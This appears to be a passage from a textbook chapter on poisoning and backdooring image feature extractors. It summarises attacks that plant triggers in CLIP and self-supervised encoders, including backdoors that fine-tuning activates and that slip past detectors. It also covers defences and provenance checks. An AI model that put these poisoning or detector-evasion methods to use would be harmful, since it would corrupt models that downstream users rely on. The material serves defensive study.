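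FCert, Wang and colleagues' method of comparing median distances, gives the simplest guarantee for Dogfish. A collision places an altered image very close to the target, but this moves the median for its class by at most one place in the sorted list of distances. With 900 images per class, 90 altered images in each class cannot change a "dog" prediction if roughly the 540th smallest distance to a dog is less than the 360th smallest distance to a fish. This condition is stricter than the earlier one for 90 flipped labels, but the user can check it for each test image without retraining.

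## When the feature extractor itself has been poisoned

FCert, voting and the other certificates limit the harm an attacker can do by changing the target data, but they don't cover changes to the extractor. An attacker who controls the extractor can alter the features of every image, even if the user has carefully checked the 1,800 Dogfish images and their labels. The attacker usually wants to plant a backdoor, which gives any image containing a chosen pattern, the *trigger*, features like those of a class the attacker has picked.

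Training without labels prevents attackers from poisoning a feature extractor by flipping labels. But self-supervised and image-text networks need so many images that suppliers often collect them automatically from the web, where anyone can post them, and nobody may check them before training. A popular extractor also serves many classifiers, so *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes a security flaw in such a network as a single point of failure.

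### Poisoned images from the web

The early evidence came from image-text networks like CLIP. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained such networks on 3 million captioned pictures from the web. Adding three poisoned pairs made a network assign one chosen photograph to a chosen wrong class, out of 1,000 classes, 40% of the time. A backdoor that worked 50% of the time took 300 pairs, or 0.01% of the training set. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall significantly.

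Both figures are for classifiers that rely on captions instead of training examples. A linear probe on the same features was just as vulnerable to the attack on a single photograph, but the backdoor sometimes failed against it. Carlini and Terzis do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the backdoor gives all triggered images similar features (a cosine similarity of 0.78, against about 0.1 for ordinary images), and a probe may assign that cluster to a class other than the attacker's target.

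Attackers can also poison feature extractors trained on images without captions. In *PoisonedEncoder*, Liu, Jia and Gong (2022) poisoned 1% of the images used for self-supervised training, then trained classifiers on the resulting features using clean labelled data from other tasks. The attack makes the classifier misclassify one chosen image. That image is unaltered, so the attack needs no trigger and is not strictly a backdoor. It succeeded in 40% to 100% of trials, depending on the data sets, and accuracy on other images usually changed by less than a percentage point. Attackers need some images of the class they want the classifier to wrongly predict, but they don't need to know the network's design or the rest of its training data.

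This attack works only if the new classifier recognises the class that the attacker wants. In one series of trials, it succeeded every time for most classes but only once in nine attempts for "dog", because the classifier recognised only half of the real dogs. A more accurate classifier may therefore be easier to attack.

Poisoning has since become more effective. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, assume an attacker who can add about 0.5% to the pretraining images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, their triggers worked 1.2 to 45.9 percentage points more often than those of earlier poisoning attacks. Detectors designed for labelled data and those for self-supervised learning both struggled to find the backdoor. A defence tailored to this attack removed the backdoor, but someone who downloads a finished network can't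 clean its training data.

### Tampered networks

An attacker who supplies the network can change its weights directly. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, planted backdoors in self-supervised networks and then trained classifiers on their features, using only clean labelled data. These classifiers assigned between 95.0% and 99.7% of test images containing the trigger to the attacker's class. One network could carry backdoors for three tasks at once, with success rates of 93% to 100%.

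The poisoned network's accuracy on ordinary images was mostly within one point of the clean network's. On house numbers it was roughly ten points higher, perhaps because the extra training happened to improve the features for that noisy data set. A user choosing between the two by accuracy would have picked the poisoned one for this task.

The attacker needs no access to the user's data, only an example of the class they want triggered images assigned to. The user's classifier must recognise that example. With one picture of a truck, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time, but with two other pictures, which the classifier got wrong, it succeeded 12% and 0.2% of the time. Using all three pictures brought the rate back to 99%, so this condition is not much of an obstacle. A more useful limit is that the user must get the network from an untrusted source, such as a dishonest developer or someone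 who republishes a tampered copy of a well-known network.

### Backdoors that appear after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor by changing the weights that carry it, but it can also activate one. One earlier attack succeeded 99% of the time when part of the network stayed frozen and 0% when the victim fine-tuned every layer. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that fine-tuning activates. They tampered with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and tested it on satellite pictures of 45 kinds of scene. On release, the network put 0.01% of pictures containing the trigger in the attacker's class. After fine-tuning on clean pictures, it put 87% there and classified 93% of ordinary pictures correctly.

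A clean test result on the downloaded network is therefore weak evidence that the classifier built from it is clean. The user has to repeat any backdoor test after fine-tuning and after each later round of training, and the test has to be able to detect this kind of backdoor. Neural Cleanse and DECREE, two detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger from the network, flagged none of five tampered networks before fine-tuning. Afterwards, Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five but did not list the true target class among its top five candidates, and DECREE again flagged none. Neither detector flagged any of ten clean networks.

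Attempts to remove the backdoor had mostly temporary effects. Pruning the fine-tuned network, which means deleting units that are inactive on clean images, lowered the attack's success to 20% but also lowered accuracy from 93% to 62%. More fine-tuning on clean images restored the accuracy but raised the attack's success to 48%. But CLIP-Inspector, a method designed for CLIP, detected all five tampered CLIP networks, and its repair cut the attack's success to 2% with 95% accuracy on clean images.

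Freezing the features may not avoid the problem. The released ResNet-50 classified only 2.1% of the satellite pictures correctly, about as well as guessing among 45 classes. Its low attack rate therefore doesn't show that its features were clean, and a probe fitted to them might already respond to the trigger. Anyone planning to use a probe should test the features with the probe in place.

The attacker must also anticipate the user's task. Jin and colleagues planted a backdoor using one set of satellite pictures and let the victim fine-tune on another set that also included the target class, car parks. The trigger then switched 87% of pictures from other classes to "car park" with the ResNet-50, 49% with a CLIP network and 40% with DINOv2. But a backdoor prepared for house numbers switched only 0.04% of images when the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits, although both tasks have the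 same ten classes. An unusual task gives some protection, because an attacker is less likely to guess it than a common one such as recognising dogs.

### Comparing features with those of other networks

The survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) argues that defences have to examine the features themselves, because these attacks change how a network arranges images as well as where a classifier draws its boundary. Three defences from 2026 do this for each new image the classifier receives.

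*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) builds on the observation that large networks trained independently tend to represent the same images as similar. A backdoor breaks this pattern for triggered images. If the suspect extractor places a photograph of a dog among the fish and two other extractors place it among the dogs, something is probably wrong. The method trains a small network on clean images to score how well the suspect's features fit those of trusted extractors, by default DINOv2 and SigLIP 2. A second version repairs the suspect's features so that they fit.

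Repair cut the average success rate of seven attacks on a self-supervised network from 99.2% to 3.4% and raised average accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66.5%. Accuracy on clean images did not fall. The repair was weakest against the 2025 Noisy Alignment attack, which still succeeded 18% of the time. The detection scores had an average AUC of 0.94 (guessing gives 0.5), and the share of false alarms depends on the threshold the user sets.

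Chen and colleagues also prove that an ideal score differs between matched and mismatched features by, on average, at least the mutual information between the suspect and trusted features, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The proof assumes that mismatched features come from an unrelated image. A real attacker could choose a similar class instead, and a dog image with wolf features should be harder to detect than one with fish features.

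The defence depends on its trusted extractors. In a test with four of them, the attack never succeeded when all four were clean. When one was corrupted, the attack still failed unless that one was SigLIP 2, in which case it succeeded 26% of the time. When all four were corrupted, it always succeeded.

### Masking parts of the image

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) detects images that contain a backdoor trigger, without a trusted extractor or extra data. It covers more and more of an image with blank patches and records the image's features at each step. The features of a clean image tend to change gradually, while those of a triggered image hardly change until the patches cover enough of the trigger to stop it working, and then jump. The method groups the recorded features by similarity and flags the image if they form more than one group.

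The table gives results for four tests in which 5% of the images carried a trigger. The last two columns show accuracy on clean images, counting every false alarm as an error.

| Attack and extractor | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Accuracy without detector | Accuracy with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% | 79.1% | 65.7% |
| DRUPE, ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 75.0% | 56.0% |
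| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| BadCLIP, transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% | 61.4% | 46.9% |

False alarms are the main cost. In the DRUPE test, the detector correctly flagged 523 triggered images and wrongly flagged 2,138 clean ones, so four out of five alarms were false. Triggered images are probably much rarer in ordinary use. If a share $\pi$ of images carries a trigger, and the detector flags a share $t$ of those and a share $f$ of clean images, the share of alarms that are real is

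$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If one image in 1,000 carries a trigger, then at the rates in the first row only about one alarm in 180 would be real. Huang and colleagues show that other settings can greatly reduce false alarms, though the detector then catches fewer triggered images. Their detector also stopped working for the CLIP transformer when heavy JPEG compression removed fine detail from the images.

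### Redrawing the image from its features

*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to draw a new picture from the suspect extractor's features. If the extractor gives a dog picture that contains the trigger the features of a banana, the new picture should show something like a banana. A trusted extractor, DINOv2 in their tests, then checks whether the original and new pictures show the same thing, and DEFUSE raises an alarm if they don't.

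Across seven attacks, DEFUSE caught 75.5% to 98.0% of triggered images, and 77.0% to 92.3% of its alarms were correct. The tests seem to have used about as many triggered images as clean ones. If so, it flagged 8% to 23% of clean images, about as many as BackdoorIDS or somewhat fewer. In a harder test in which 1% of images were infected, Chen and colleagues report clear success only against the backdoor that Carlini and Terzis introduced.

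DEFUSE can also clean an image by replacing it with the redrawn version. This cut the success of two attacks on CLIP from 95% to 8% and from 89% to zero. But accuracy on the triggered images rose from zero to only 22% and 28%, because redrawing loses much of what the picture showed, so DEFUSE is more useful as a detector.

The defence assumes a trusted extractor, a trusted diffusion model and a large set of mostly clean images for adapting that model. It did little harm when about 3% of the images in this set were triggered. Attackers who knew the defence lowered its AUC to 0.78 by making small changes to each image, and adding random noise to the images brought it back to 0.90.

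The Platonic Defense and DEFUSE both require a trusted extractor, and anyone who has one could fit the probe to its features and discard the suspect network. These defences therefore make sense mainly when the suspect network handles a task that the trusted one does badly, such as classifying tissue slides. But then the trusted network may also be unreliable for checking the suspect network's features.

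### What an outsider can touch

The way an extractor learned determines how outsiders can influence it.

| Source of the features | What an outsider can supply | Usual check before training |
|---|---|---|
| Images with checked labels | Images whose labels look correct | People compare images with their classes |
| Images with labels from the public | Images and labels | Varies, and may be slight |
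| Images with captions from the web | Images and captions | Automatic cleaning |
| Images alone from the web | Images | Automatic cleaning |

Carlini and Terzis point out that an attacker who can mislabel an image ties it directly to the wrong class, whereas one who poisons an image-text network can only try to control the image's features and hope that a later classifier assigns them to the intended class. But people who check labels make it harder to add bad examples. Automatic cleaning removes duplicates and obvious errors but is not designed to stop an attacker. Neither training on labels nor training on image-text pairs protects against a supplier who tampers with the finished weights.

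Carlini and Terzis needed to poison 0.01% of their data for many of their backdoors, and they say that earlier clean-label attacks on supervised networks needed about 1%. This does not show that learning from captions is 100 times as vulnerable as learning from labels, because the earlier attackers had to leave the labels correct, while the attacker here could write any caption. The data sets also differ in size. One per cent of 50,000 images is 500, only somewhat more than the 300 pairs in the caption experiment.

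Jin and colleagues' backdoor worked better on a ResNet-50 trained with labels than on CLIP or DINOv2, but neither comparison isolates the effect of labels. The ResNet has a different design from the other two, and the CLIP network had itself been fine-tuned with labels. A fair test would train the same network on the same images with and without labels, and give the attacker equal access to both.

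### Checks before relying on an extractor

The easiest precaution is to check where the network came from. The user should download it from its original developer, record the exact version, and compare the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the developer publishes. This can reveal a tampered copy, but not a dishonest developer or poisoned images in the original training data. A documented training set is therefore a further reason to prefer one extractor over another of similar accuracy.

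A second extractor from a different developer gives some protection against both. The Dogfish user can fit a probe to each extractor, run both probes on every new image and check by hand any image on which they disagree. If each probe is right on 98% of ordinary images, they will disagree on at most 4%, far below the false alarm rate of BackdoorIDS. The check fails if the same trigger works on both networks, so two networks trained on different data, such as DINOv3 and an image-text network, are a better pair than two versions of the same model. Both probes learn from the same labels, so their agreement does not rule out flipped labels. If the user fine-tunes either network, they have to repeat the comparison with the fine-tuned version.

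In-domain pretraining removes the outside supplier. It suits users who have more control over the images than over any available extractor, for example because they took the photographs themselves and only the labels came from strangers. Training should start from random weights, because further training of a borrowed network can leave a backdoor in place or even activate one. This case for in-domain pretraining is based on who has access to the data; the experiments above do not test it as a defence. If strangers also supplied the images, the risk returns on a smaller scale. The 1% that Liu and colleagues poisoned in the PoisonedEncoder experiments would be only 18 Dogfish images, although a set that small might respond differently. With so few images, the user would probably also lose some accuracy.
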